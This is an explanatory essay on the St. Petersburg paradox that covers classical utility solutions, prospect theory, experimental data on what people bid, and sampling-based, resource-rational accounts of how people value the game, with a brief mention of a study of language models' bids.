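# The St. Petersburg Paradox and Probability Judgement by Sampling

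## The game, its expected value and the older answers

The St. Petersburg paradox is a puzzle in the theory of rational choice about a coin-tossing game. The game's expected payoff is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay more than a few dollars to play. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have argued since 1713 about what a sensible person ought to pay. More recently, some cognitive scientists have asked how people arrive at the small sums they offer. They propose that people imagine or recall a handful of outcomes and judge from those, and they apply the same idea to probability judgements in general.

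The rules are short. A player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. Heads on the first toss pays $1, on the second $2, on the third $4, and so on, so that heads on toss *n* pays 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars. Researchers call the smallest prize the seed, and the most that a person says he or she would pay to play is that person's bid. (Some authors start the prizes at $2, which doubles every payoff and changes nothing else.)

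| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize | Chance of winning this much or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | $1 | $0.50 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $2 | $0.50 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $4 | $0.50 | 7/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 | $8 | $0.50 | 15/16 |
| 5 | 1/32 | $16 | $0.50 | 31/32 |
| 6 | 1/64 | $32 | $0.50 | 63/64 |

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each payoff multiplied by its probability. In this game the prize doubles each time the probability halves, so every row adds another 50 cents. Because the rows never end, the sum eventually passes any finite price, but it grows very slowly. It takes forty rows to reach $20, and the fortieth row has a prize of about $550 billion at odds of roughly one in a trillion.

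A typical play pays only $1 or $2. Half of all plays pay $1 and the other half pay $2 or more, so any amount between $1 and $2 is a median payoff, and the usual convention is to take the midpoint, $1.50. Someone who paid $20 for a ticket would lose money 31 times out of 32.

Nicolaus Bernoulli described a version of the game with a die in a letter of September 1713, and the Genevan mathematician Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. The game produces a conflict between a respected rule, expected value, and nearly everyone's judgement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, it is not a paradox in the strict logical sense, since nobody derives a contradiction from it. The rule's valuation is also odd because it exceeds every prize the game can pay.

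### Bernoulli's answer

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the best-known answer, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (English translation 1954), in 1738 in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. He argued that people should weigh money by its utility, its subjective worth to them, and that a thousand ducats mean more to a pauper than to a rich man. He supposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. A gamble's expected utility is the same sum as before with utilities in place of payoffs, and its certainty equivalent is the sure amount of money with that utility.

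For a player who owns nothing the calculation fits on two lines:

½ ln 1 + ¼ ln 2 + ⅛ ln 4 + 1/16 ln 8 + …

= ln 2 × (0/2 + 1/4 + 2/8 + 3/16 + …) = ln 2 × 1

The series in the bracket adds up to exactly 1, so the expected utility is ln 2 and the game is worth 2 ducats. For a player with wealth *W*, the certainty equivalent *C* solves

ln(*W* + *C*) = ½ ln(*W* + 1) + ¼ ln(*W* + 2) + ⅛ ln(*W* + 4) + …

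Bernoulli found that *C* is about 3 ducats for someone with 10, about 4 for someone with 100 and about 6 for someone with 1,000. He remarked that a player would need a tremendous fortune to justify paying 20. Solving the equation for that price gives a fortune of nearly 300 billion ducats.

Strictly, *C* is what the game is worth to someone who already holds a ticket. A buyer has to subtract the price from wealth in every row, which gives a slightly different figure, as Bernoulli also saw. The difference is tiny unless the player has very little money. Cramer had reached a similar answer ten years earlier, valuing the game at 2.9 ducats by using a square root in place of the logarithm.

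This is hard to fault mathematically as a treatment of the original game, but the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that one can simply raise the prizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tabulates such a game for a player whose utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize. The prizes are 10², 10⁴, 10⁸ and 10¹⁶ dollars and so on, with utilities of 2, 4, 8 and 16. Each row adds 1 unit to the expected utility, so the sum is again infinite. Cox, Kroll and colleagues note in *The St. Petersburg Paradox Despite Risk-seeking Preferences* that this can be done for any utility function that rises without limit, by making the prize on toss *n* the sum of money that has utility 2ⁿ.

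Only a ceiling on utility blocks the trick. Cramer had proposed one, supposing that no sum above 2²⁴ ducats (nearly 17 million) would please him more than 2²⁴ ducats would, which reduces the game's value to 13 ducats. Seidl (2012), in *The Petersburg Paradox*, holds that a ceiling is the real answer and that the other proposals are disguised attempts to justify one. But a ceiling describes human wants poorly. Neugebauer, in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, doubts that anyone would be indifferent between a huge sum and twice that sum, since they would at least want the extra money for their children.

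Peters (2011), in *Menger 1934 revisited*, is the one notable dissenter from Menger. He objects that Menger left the ticket price out of the calculation. As the price approaches everything the player owns, the logarithm of what remains falls towards minus infinity, so logarithmic utility does set a finite limit on the price. Peters also observes that Menger's own example is strange, because its smallest prize is more than six times the player's fortune, so paying the whole fortune for a ticket would not be foolish. He is right about the example, but the limit he finds is of little use because it can be almost the player's whole fortune. If the prizes are exp(2ⁿ) dollars, a variant that Peters himself considers, the smallest is $7.39. A player with $10,000 and logarithmic utility should still pay $9,999 for a ticket, and three times out of four would end up with less than $56. Varma (2013),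 in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, also defends Menger's result.

### Finite banks, tiny chances and prospect theory

A more practical answer is that no bank could honour the bet. If a bank owns 2³⁰ dollars, a little over a billion, and hands over everything when the prize exceeds that, the game's expected value is only $16. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand replied that the payment need not be money. As Nobandegani, Castanheira and colleagues (2019) recount in *A Resource-Rational Process-Level Account of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, he suggested grains of sand or molecules of hydrogen, and people remain just as reluctant. The economist Paul Samuelson correctly answered that endless doubling exhausts any stock, however small the units. But a player can still evaluate an imaginary game, and $16 is several times what most people offer. Doubting the bank also doesn't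 help anyone who takes expected values at face value, because any nonzero chance that it will pay every prize in full still makes the expected value infinite.

Nicolaus Bernoulli preferred to treat very small chances as zero. In correspondence quoted by Neugebauer, he set the threshold at 1/64, which leaves five rows of the table and a value of 2.50 ducats. The naturalist Buffon set it at 1/10,000, reasoning that a healthy man of fifty-six ignores his chance of dying within the day, which is about that small. His threshold makes the game worth $6.50. Daniel Bernoulli wanted 1/100,000, which makes it worth $8.00. The answer therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and nobody has a principled way to choose one.

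The psychological objection is more serious. Nobandegani and colleagues stress that people give rare, extreme events too much weight in many other choices and judgements, and the rare events in this game are extreme. The evidence from the game itself is mixed. Neugebauer found that allowing more than a handful of tosses did not change bids, and concluded that people disregard chances of 1/64 or less. But any way of valuing the game that seldom includes long runs of tails would also produce flat bids.

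Cox and colleagues reversed the game. They offered fifteen students a fee of *n* euros to play a version in which the student paid 2 euros if the first heads came on the first toss, 4 if it came on the second, and so on up to toss *n*, and nothing if heads never came. Someone who ignored chances of 1/64 or less would see an expected loss of only €5 against the €9 fee in the nine-toss version, and would like the longest versions best. But the students rejected the longer versions more often. The sample is small, but the result is some evidence against the idea that people ignore small chances.

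Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published cumulative prospect theory in 1992, and many economists regard it as the leading description of how people choose under risk. The theory builds in the overweighting of small probabilities by replacing probabilities with decision weights. For a small probability *p*, the weighting function behaves roughly like *p* to the power γ, where γ is less than 1. A gain of *x* dollars has the value *x* to the power α. From one row of the game to the next, the value of the prize grows by a factor of 2 to the power α, and the weight shrinks by a factor of 2 to the power γ. The sum of the weighted values stays finite only if α is smaller than γ, the condition that Blavatskyy (2005) derived in *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?*.

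Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and γ at 0.61. With these values, each row contributes about 1.2 times as much as the row before, so the sum grows faster than it does for plain expected value. Of the eight sets of published estimates that Blavatskyy collected, only two satisfy the condition.

Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that with the usual parameter values, cumulative prospect theory can assign infinite value to a gamble whose expected value is finite. For example, if the prizes grow by 80% with each toss instead of doubling, the expected value is $5. But with Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, each row far down the table contributes about 10% more than the one before, so the total has no limit. This never happens in expected utility theory if the utility function is concave, meaning that each extra dollar adds no more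 utility than the one before.

Rieger and Wang propose a different weighting function to solve the problem. The original prospect theory of 1979 avoided it by assuming that people discard extremely unlikely outcomes before weighing the rest, as Nicolaus Bernoulli had suggested. People overweight rare events in many settings, yet they bid on this game as though its rare, large payoffs hardly mattered.

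### What people should pay and how they decide

Most of these answers conflate a question about rationality, what an ideal agent should pay, with a question about psychology, how people decide what they do pay. Menger's enormous prizes show that a rule gives absurd advice in some imaginable game. That bears on rationality, but it does little to explain why a student offers $2 for the ordinary game. Buffon made the opposite mistake when he inferred what everyone should ignore from what men of fifty-six do ignore.

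The sampling models start from psychology and describe how people might arrive at a bid. Their proponents also claim that this method is resource-rational, meaning that it is roughly the best a mind can do with limited time and effort. Even if they are right, that justifies the method but doesn't settle what the game would be worth to an agent with unlimited time.

Bernoulli's formula values the game at about 4 ducats for a player who has 100, but it doesn't describe how the player arrives at that value. Presumably no player has ever summed the series in his head. A process-level model has to state the steps by which a mind reaches a judgement as well as the judgement itself, so it can be tested against more kinds of evidence. If people draw outcomes at random, for instance, then the same person may give different bids on different days, and more time to think may change the bid in a predictable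 direction.

The steps in question come from a standard technique in statistics. To estimate an average that is too laborious to compute, draw some outcomes at random and average those. Statisticians call this Monte Carlo estimation, and each outcome drawn is a sample. With *s* samples *o*₁ to *o*ₛ, the estimate of an expected utility is

[*u*(*o*₁) + *u*(*o*₂) + … + *u*(*o*ₛ)] / *s*

For a well-behaved gamble the typical error shrinks with the square root of *s*, so halving it takes four times as many samples.

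The St. Petersburg game has no finite expected value in dollars, so the average of sampled payoffs has no finite value to converge to. Buffon had a child play the game 2,048 times, and the average payoff was 4.9 ducats. The mathematician William Feller later proved that the fair price per play grows with the number of plays *n* as half the base-2 logarithm of *n*, which is 5.5 for Buffon's experiment and only about 10 for a million plays. Anyone who judges the game from a modest sample will therefore usually arrive at a modest figure, even without a concave utility function or a threshold below which they ignore small chances.

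Drawing samples can be difficult because a mind or computer may be able to tell that one outcome is twice as likely as another without knowing the full list of probabilities. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples with a random walk, which needs only these relative probabilities. In its most common form, the Metropolis–Hastings method, each step proposes an outcome near the current one and moves there if it is at least as probable. If it is less probable, the walk moves there with a chance equal to the proposed outcome's probability divided by the current one's, and otherwise stays put.

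In the St. Petersburg game, the walk might move up or down one toss at a time. A step from "heads on toss 3" to "heads on toss 4" halves the probability, so the walker accepts it half the times it is proposed, and always accepts the step back. Over a long walk, it spends half its time at toss 1, a quarter at toss 2, and so on, matching the table. After only a few steps, its position still depends heavily on where it started. Nobandegani and colleagues use this method to produce the single outcome from which each simulated player values the game, but their walk targets different probabilities from the coin's.

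## What people bid, and how bids change with the game

For most of the game's history, the evidence about what people would pay was anecdotal. Neugebauer cites a 1984 textbook by Haim Levy and Marshall Sarnat, who had asked a group of students how much they would pay to play. Most would pay two or three dollars, a few would pay as much as eight, and none would pay more. Later experiments confirm that bids are low, but their results differ on how low they are and which changes to the game affect them.

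The most detailed data come from Hayden and Platt's *The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg paradox* (2009). They offered the game to 20 students for real money and asked another 220 people what they would pay in principle. Nobandegani and colleagues later tested their sampling model on these bids.

Each student in the real-money group received $5 or $10 one week before the experiment, so that it would feel like their own money by then. The experimenter explained the game, provided pen and paper, and set no time limit. A folded slip of paper had a price written on it. If the student's bid was higher than the price, the student paid the price and played; if it was lower, there was no sale. Because the bid affected whether the student played but not the price, the best strategy was to bid exactly what the game was worth to them. The median bid was $1.75.

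The slip gave only a rough measure of what people would pay, though. Hayden and Platt drew its price from the game's own payoffs and moved it up or down by a cent to avoid ties, so the price was about $1 half the time, about $2 a quarter of the time, and never in between. A bid of $1.25 therefore had the same consequences as a bid of $1.75, so we can safely infer only that the middle bidder would buy at about $1 and not at about $2.

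For the hypothetical bids, Hayden and Platt emailed 700 people who had volunteered for surveys after a New York Times article about the behavioural economist Dan Ariely. They closed the survey once 200 had answered, and added 20 psychology students. The volunteers probably knew more about such puzzles than most people. One respondent, who bid $1.50, remarked that a completely rational person would pay anything to play.

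| Hypothetical bid | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14 | 6% |
| Less than $1 | 26 | 12% |
| $1 | 68 | 31% |
| Between $1 and $2 | 13 | 6% |
| $2 | 43 | 20% |
| More than $2 | 56 | 25% |

The highest bid was $50,000 and the median was $1.50, though only seven people bid $1.50. The median falls among the thirteen people who bid between the two peaks, and it would have been $1 if three of them had bid $1 instead. Forty people bid less than $1, even though the game never pays less than that. They must have misunderstood the game, distrusted it, or disliked gambling enough to turn down a sure profit.

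### Changing the seed, the length and the number of plays

Hayden and Platt also asked for bids on altered versions of the game. They first changed the seed. The paper's text lists seeds of 1 cent, 50 cents, $1 and $4, while the labels on its graph read 2 cents, 50 cents, $1 and $10. The wording of the questions, printed in the *Supplement to "The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg Paradox"*, agrees with the text, and includes a 99-cent version that the paper leaves out. (The graph's vertical scale also stops at $7, which is too low for a $10 seed, where the median payoff would be $15.)

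Bids rose in proportion to the seed and stayed close to one and a half times its size. Bernoulli's logarithm instead predicts relatively higher bids for smaller seeds. By his figures, a player who owns $10 should value the $1 game at about $3. The same player owns 1,000 cents, and so should value the 1-cent game at about 6 cents, which is twice as much relative to the seed. Doubts about the bank's solvency would also make small seeds relatively more attractive, but Hayden and Platt found no sign that they were.

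They next capped the game so that it stopped after 3, 5, 8, 10 or 15 tails in a row and paid $8, $32, $256, $1,024 or $32,768, respectively. The expected value rises from $2.50 for the shortest version to $8.50 for the longest, yet the median bid was always $1.50 or $2. Four of the five capped versions came one after another in the same survey, so some respondents may have repeated their last answer. But the same people changed their bids when the seed changed, so they can't all have been answering without thinking.

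Repetition had a large effect on bids. Hayden and Platt offered 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 plays, and the amount people bid per game, not just in total, rose at each step.

It makes sense to bid more per game for a larger batch, because the median payoff per game rises with the number of plays. A single play has a median payoff of $1.50. Two plays pay $2 in total a quarter of the time and $3 another quarter of the time, so half of all pairs pay $3 or less and the other half pay $4 or more. The midpoint is $3.50, or $1.75 per game. The median keeps rising because a larger batch is more likely to include a long run of tails, which lifts the average. Hayden and Platt estimated the median by simulating 10,000 batches of each size. Feller's formula, which is only accurate for large batches, gives $3.30 per game for 100 plays and $5.00 for 1,000. The bids rose with the median but exceeded it at 100 and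 1,000 plays.

The size of the rise is less certain than its direction. As worded, the survey required respondents to give one price for the whole series, but the paper reports bids per game without explaining the conversion. Someone who misread the question about 100 plays and answered "$2", meaning $2 a game, would appear in the data as offering 2 cents a game.

Hayden and Platt also wrongly argue that the rise in bids refutes diminishing marginal utility, which they say necessarily makes each game worth less when there are more of them. A player with logarithmic utility and no other wealth values one play at $2 and two plays at $4.82, or $2.41 each, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over two plays. The value per game also rises for a player who has savings. The seed experiment is much better evidence against Bernoulli than the repetition experiment.

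### The median heuristic and the expectation heuristic

Hayden and Platt explain their results with the median heuristic, on which people value the game by its middle payoff instead of its average. Michel Treisman had proposed a close rival in 1983, the expectation heuristic. On his account, a person first works out how long the game is likely to last. The average length is

1 × ½ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ⅛ + 4 × 1/16 + … = 2 tosses

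and the person then bids the prize for a game of that length, which is $2.

| Version | Median heuristic | Expectation heuristic | Bids in Hayden and Platt's study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | $1 to $2, by convention $1.50 | $2 | $1.50 hypothetical, $1.75 real |
| Other seeds | 1.5 × seed | 2 × seed | About 1.5 × seed |
| Capped at $8 to $32,768 | $1.50 | $2 or slightly less | $1.50 or $2 |
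| 10, 100 or 1,000 plays, per game | Rises with the number of plays | $2 | Rose with the number of plays |
| Prize grows by $5 per toss ($1, $6, $11, …) | $3.50 | $6 | Asked but not reported |

Hayden and Platt prefer the median heuristic, partly because bids came in slightly below $2. That is weak evidence, since a group split between $1 and $2 can have a median bid of $1.50. The split is compatible with their heuristic, because any amount from $1 to $2 is a median payoff, but it would also appear if each person imagined a single play and bid whatever it paid. The rise in bids with repetition is stronger evidence against Treisman, although someone who uses his shortcut for one game might reasonably switch to another method for a thousand. The version in the last row of the table would have distinguished the two heuristics best, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

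They also argue that the median is the right quantity to use because the game's expected value is undefined rather than infinite. They are wrong about the expected value, because every prize is positive and so the sum can only go to infinity. The median may still be a better guide to the result of a single play.

Respondents could explain their answers, and Hayden and Platt sorted the 254 comments they received into six categories:

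- 105 referred to the chance of a given outcome
- 91 were irrelevant or fitted nowhere else
- 29 mentioned an aversion to risk or gambling
- 13 described simulating the game
- 8 mentioned something like a utility curve
- 8 doubted that the offer was genuine or could be honoured

Hayden and Platt count the 105 comments as support for the median heuristic. But the example they print comes from someone who bid $8, reasoning that this left a 12.5% chance of at least breaking even. That person was certainly thinking about probabilities, but wasn't bidding the median. The 13 simulators are more interesting for a theory of sampling. One of them spent 30 seconds "flipping a coin in my pocket a few times" and arrived at $2. Thirteen comments is not many, but people often can't say how they reached a judgement, and someone who briefly pictured a few outcomes might well describe this as thinking about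 the chances.

The median heuristic would be a poor general theory of choice. A one-in-a-thousand chance of $10,000 has a median payoff of zero, so the heuristic implies that people would pay nothing for it, yet people buy lottery tickets. Hayden and Platt accept this and confine their claim to the St. Petersburg game. They suspect that people combine several strategies, and acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same bids.

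*Experts, Novices, and the St. Petersburg paradox* (Bottom, Bontempo and Holtgrave, 1989) had already reported support for Treisman's expectation heuristic. The study asked students and professionals in statistics, economics and management science to write down sealed bids for an imaginary auction. Neugebauer describes four versions of the game, which were one with a $2 seed, the same game with $5 added to every prize, with $10 added, and with every prize doubled. The expectation heuristic predicts bids of $4, $9, $14 and $8, and the median heuristic predicts $3, $8, $13 and $6. Bottom and colleagues concluded that both experts and novices bid in line with the expectation heuristic, but the predictions are so close that Hayden and Platt think the data may support the median heuristic. According to Neugebauer, a 1990 article by Rivero and colleagues presents the same data, so it is not a second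 confirmation.

Bottom and colleagues also reported a suggestion from the psychologist Lola Lopes that people may refuse any price that gives them more than an even chance of losing money. In the standard game, someone who pays $2 loses money half the time, and someone who pays any more loses money at least three-quarters of the time. This rule therefore also sets the highest acceptable price at $2, but without relying on the average length of the game.

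### Fixed prices, losses and waiting times

The median heuristic does worse when people choose whether to accept a stated price. Cox, Sadiraj and Vogt (2008), in *On the Empirical Relevance of St. Petersburg Lotteries*, offered thirty people in Magdeburg the chance to play nine capped games with their own money. The *n*-toss version paid €2 if heads first came on the first toss, €4 if it first came on the second and so on, and nothing if heads never came. Its expected value was *n* euros and its price was 25 cents less. One of each participant's nine decisions, chosen at random afterwards, counted for real.

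| Maximum tosses | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | €0.75 | €1.75 | €2.75 | €3.75 | €4.75 | €5.75 | €6.75 | €7.75 | €8.75 |
| Share who accepted | 87% | 87% | 80% | 63% | 53% | 43% | 27% | 20% | 17% |

Cox and colleagues tested whether people maximise expected value, which would mean accepting all nine offers. Twenty-six of the thirty participants turned down at least one. The results also conflict with the median heuristic. The median payoff is €2 in every version with two or more tosses, so nobody who valued the games by their median should pay €2.75 for the three-toss version. Four-fifths of the participants did, and just over half paid €4.75 for the five-toss version. Treisman's rule values these games at about €4 and fits the results somewhat better, but it can't explain why acceptance fell gradually instead of dropping off at one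 price.

The reversed game, in which students could take a fee to accept possible losses, is even stronger evidence against the median heuristic. The median loss was €2 in every version with two or more tosses, while the fee was highest for the longest version. Someone who looked only at the median would therefore have been most willing to play the longest version, but the students' choices showed the opposite pattern.

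Eike Kroll and Bodo Vogt, later joined by Cox and others, got a similar result using time instead of money. Participants faced a wait of either 10 or 45 minutes in a laboratory cabin without a phone or a book. They could accept a game with up to *n* tosses, which cut their wait by *n* minutes. The game then added 2 minutes if the first heads came on the first toss, 4 if it came on the second, and so on, or nothing if heads never came. On average, the cut and the additions cancelled out. The researchers expected people to accept, because 27 of 36 other participants had been risk-seeking when choosing between pairs of uncertain waits. But participants refused more often as the maximum number of tosses increased. None of the 25 people with the 10-minute wait accepted all nine versions, and the 25 with the 45-minute wait behaved much the same.

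Kroll and Vogt's experiment is less decisive than it looks as evidence that something other than a concave utility for money keeps bids low, though it is often read that way, including by Hayden and Platt. Participants showed a taste for risk when uncertain waits ranged from 5 to 60 minutes, but someone with the 10-minute wait who accepted the nine-toss game could end up in the cabin for 513 minutes, more than eight hours. A person willing to gamble with half an hour can still be unwilling to risk a whole working day. The result does count against the median heuristic, since the nine-toss game takes 9 minutes off the wait and adds a median of only 2.

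### How the question affects the bid

Neugebauer ran the largest set of experiments, with the standard seed of €1. In his auctions, the highest bidder in a classroom bought the game with their own money at the second-highest bid and played it in front of the class. In a separate survey, interviewers in a university restaurant in Hanover asked people the most they would pay.

| Experiment | Bidders | Median bid |
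|---|---|---|
| Hayden and Platt, price on a slip | 20 | $1.75 |
| Hayden and Platt, hypothetical | 220 | $1.50 |
| Neugebauer, auctions in Hanover, top prize €250 or more | about 130 | €1.50 to €2.01 |
| Neugebauer, auctions in Granada, top prize €32 or more | 193 | €1.50 to €2.00 |
| Neugebauer, restaurant survey, top prize €32 or more | 261 | €3.00 |
| Neugebauer, unbriefed first-year students, 2006 | 115 | €0.10 to €0.99 |

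In the restaurant survey, people gave higher figures when they only had to name an amount. The interviewers then offered to sell them the game for €5. Of the 99 people who had said they would pay €5 or more, only 19 bought it, and everyone who had named €50 or €100 refused. Hayden and Platt, in contrast, found no significant difference between their real and hypothetical bids, and concluded that the method matters little. With only twenty real bids, they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

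Neugebauer left the 2006 session out of his main analysis because the median bids were below the smallest prize. The students had stayed on after a lecture that finished early and took part without a briefing. Two of the four groups had a median bid of €0.99, which looks like an attempt to guarantee a profit of one cent. Bidding low for this reason makes no sense in a second-price auction, because your own bid doesn't set the price you pay. But people who don't see this will tend to bid less than they think the game is worth.

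Listing prices seems to push bids in the other direction. About half of the participants in Magdeburg were willing to pay €4.75 for a game with a €2 seed, which corresponds to nearly €2.40 for the standard game, even though their game was limited to five tosses. The list may have made such prices seem normal. Bids also depend on who is bidding. In two small classes in Rome, the median bid was €1 among eleven master's students and €6 among nine MBA students.

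Neugebauer also disagrees with Hayden and Platt about short games. In the restaurant survey, the median bid was €1 when the top prize was €10, €2 when it was €16, and €3 for every higher cap. Bids in the Granada auctions rose less, from €1.10 when the top prize was €16 to €1.58 when it was €32. Hayden and Platt found no such effect, even with a cap of $8. One likely reason is that their respondents valued several versions in a row, whereas each of Neugebauer's valued only one. The median payoff is €1.50 at all these caps, so the median heuristic does not predict the rise. Neugebauer points out that Treisman's heuristic does not predict it either.

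He also found an effect of income. In the restaurant survey's longer games, stated bids rose by 75 cents with each step up a scale of eight income brackets. Bernoulli would have expected such an effect, but neither heuristic allows for one. However, the estimate depends on averages, so a few people who named very large sums and then refused to pay €5 could have influenced it heavily.

A low bid by itself reveals little about how the bidder arrived at it. For example, in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the game to 28 language models, with prizes starting at $2. At a temperature of 0.7, which allows some randomness in the answers, 26 of the models gave finite bids. The median was $10, equivalent to $5 in the standard game, which is higher than most people's bids but looks similarly cautious. Huang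 and colleagues then capped the game at 20 tosses, making its expected value exactly $21. They classified 26 models, not necessarily the same ones, as following the mathematics in this version, meaning that they bid exactly $21 or, failing that, gave an impossible or infinite bid. A cap can only reduce what a player wins, so it makes no sense to bid $10 for the unlimited game and $21 for the capped one. Presumably the models calculated the expected value when it was finite and used some other method when it wasn't. People barely change their bids when a game has a cap this high, so they are probably not doing the same calculation.

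## Why a few samples might be enough

Averaging a few imagined plays is a crude way to value a gamble, but more careful methods take more time and effort. Whether the crude method is sensible depends on how much accuracy the extra effort would buy. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, turn this comparison into a definition. Of all the mental procedures that a given brain can run, the resource-rational one has the highest value of

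expected payoff of the decision − expected cost of reaching it

The procedure uses time and mental capacity that the person could have used for something else, and the value of that alternative use counts against the procedure. Standard expected utility theory leaves this out, so in that theory the best action is the one with the highest expected utility, even if finding it would take a lifetime.

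The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people do better to take the first option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. Someone who wants to win at least $5 might pick the second of seven gambles because all its payoffs are above $5, and never look at the other five. Satisficing is resource-rational for some problems in which information takes time or effort to get, but it is not resource-rational by definition.

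Other psychologists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer, have catalogued simple rules known as fast-and-frugal heuristics. A person might judge by a single cue, go through several cues one at a time, or count the cues for and against. Simsek and Buckmann (2015), in *Learning From Small Samples*, found that a learner can make substantial progress with such rules after only a few examples. Researchers usually propose a heuristic and then test how well it works. Resource-rational analysis instead starts with the task and the time and effort that thinking takes, and derives the heuristic from them. Lieder and colleagues derived a new rule this way for low-stakes bets in which one outcome is far more probable than the rest. The rule is to check only what each bet pays if that outcome occurs, and to take the first bet that pays enough. In a follow-up experiment, people used the rule for such bets.

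Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and experience have already found good procedures, and that people use these. People then don't have to weigh the benefits of a procedure against the time and effort it takes, which would often be harder than the decision itself.

### The argument for deciding from one sample

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, made the best-known case that a tiny number of samples can be the best number. They wanted to explain a pattern in people's judgements. In one experiment, people heard how long a cake had already been in the oven and guessed its total baking time. The median guess was close to the ideal answer according to probability theory, but individual guesses were scattered in much the same proportions as real baking times, as though each person had thought of only one or two cakes. Critics had argued that a mind working from two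 samples isn't doing probabilistic inference in any useful sense. Vul and colleagues reply that it may be doing it as well as it should, given these assumptions:

- A person can draw independent samples from the right probability distribution.
- The person only has to choose an option, and doesn't need to know exactly how likely it is to be right.
- All correct choices pay the same amount, and all wrong choices cost the same amount.
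- Each sample takes time.
- The person faces many such decisions and wants to earn as much as possible per hour.

Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. The bridge is faster with probability *p*, and *p* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A driver who knew *p* would take the likelier route and be right 75% of the time on average. A driver who imagines the traffic once, and takes whichever route came out faster, chooses the bridge with probability *p* and is right with probability

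*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

which averages 67%. With three imagined journeys, the majority favours the bridge with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, and the average accuracy is 70%. For any odd number *k* of samples, it works out at

3/4 − 1/(4(*k* + 2))

The first sample raises accuracy 17 percentage points above that of a blind guess, the next two together add about 3, and unlimited further samples would add only 5 more.

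Now suppose that each decision takes 10 seconds to carry out and each sample takes 1 second.

| Samples per decision | Accuracy | Decisions per hour | Correct per hour | Correct minus wrong per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 360 | 180 | 0 |
| 1 | 66.7% | 327 | 218 | 109 |
| 3 | 70% | 277 | 194 | 111 |
| 5 | 71.4% | 240 | 171 | 103 |

One sample is easily the best choice when mistakes carry no penalty, but three are very slightly better than one when the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct choice.

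The best number of samples depends on how long the action takes compared with a sample. If mistakes carry no penalty, one sample beats a blind guess once the action takes more than 3 times as long, and three samples overtake one only at 39 times. If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a success, one sample is best up to a ratio of 9. Vul and colleagues give similar figures. They find that sampling becomes worthwhile at a ratio of 2 or more, and that one sample is best below 10 when mistakes are penalised. Lieder and Griffiths summarise the finding differently, writing that one sample is best when the action takes at most three times as long as the sample. That is true only if mistakes are penalised. If they aren't, a person in that range shouldn't sample at all.

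Vul and colleagues reached much the same conclusion for people who can stop sampling early once the evidence looks clear, and for choices among as many as 32 options. They also considered tasks that reward getting close to a target. Careful aim is pointless if you are dropping a ball of paper into a bin on the street from the Empire State Building, or into a bin an inch below your hand. Taking many samples is worthwhile only for moderately difficult throws, and only when each sample takes little time.

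### Imagining the St. Petersburg game

This argument applies poorly to the St. Petersburg game because the prizes are so unequal. Vul and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of Russian roulette, in which someone who decides from one sample will fail to think of the bullet five times out of six. The St. Petersburg game's expected value is also infinite, so every finite estimate is infinitely far off, and we can't use the mean-squared error (the average squared gap between an estimate and the true value) to measure how much another sample would help.

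We can still work out what someone would bid after imagining a few plays at their true probabilities and averaging the payoffs.

| Plays imagined | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of the average payoff | $1.50 | $1.75 | $2.25 | $2.75 | About $6.75 |
| Half the base-2 logarithm of the number of plays | $0 | $0.50 | $1.00 | $1.50 | $5.50 |

Doubling the number of plays adds about 50 cents to the typical average, because the longest run of tails is typically one toss longer, which brings one more 50-cent row of the payoff table into the average. Feller's law describes this growth. Strictly, the law is that the ratio of the average to half the logarithm of the number of plays approaches 1. In dollars, the typical average stays about $1.25 above the formula, so the formula is a poor guide for a handful of plays. A person would have to imagine nearly 200 billion plays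 before the typical average reached $20.

Buffon's trial averaged 4.91 per game, which is lower than is typical for 2,048 games. Of these, 1,061 ended on the first toss, and the six longest ended on the ninth and paid 256 each. About four games in 2,048 should last beyond the ninth toss, and the chance that none will is under 2%. One game of ten tosses would have raised the average by about 0.25.

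Small samples explain some of the detail in Hayden and Platt's survey as well as the low bids. If everyone imagined one play and bid what it paid, half would bid $1, a quarter would bid $2 and a quarter would bid more. The actual shares were 31%, 20% and 25%. Bids would also rise in proportion to the seed, as they did, and a cap on the prizes would hardly matter. The higher bids per game for larger batches are harder to explain. Someone who imagined all hundred plays would bid more for each, but the theory assumes that people save effort by imagining only a few.

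Sampling also explains why acceptance fell gradually as the games got longer in Cox and colleagues' Magdeburg experiment, since different people would imagine different outcomes. But a single sample per person predicts too little acceptance of the shorter games. Only 38% of people would imagine a payoff above the €2.75 price of the three-toss game, but 80% accepted it. For the five-toss game, which was priced at €4.75, the prediction is 22%, but 53% accepted. The prediction for the nine-toss game is 12%, fairly close to the observed 17%.

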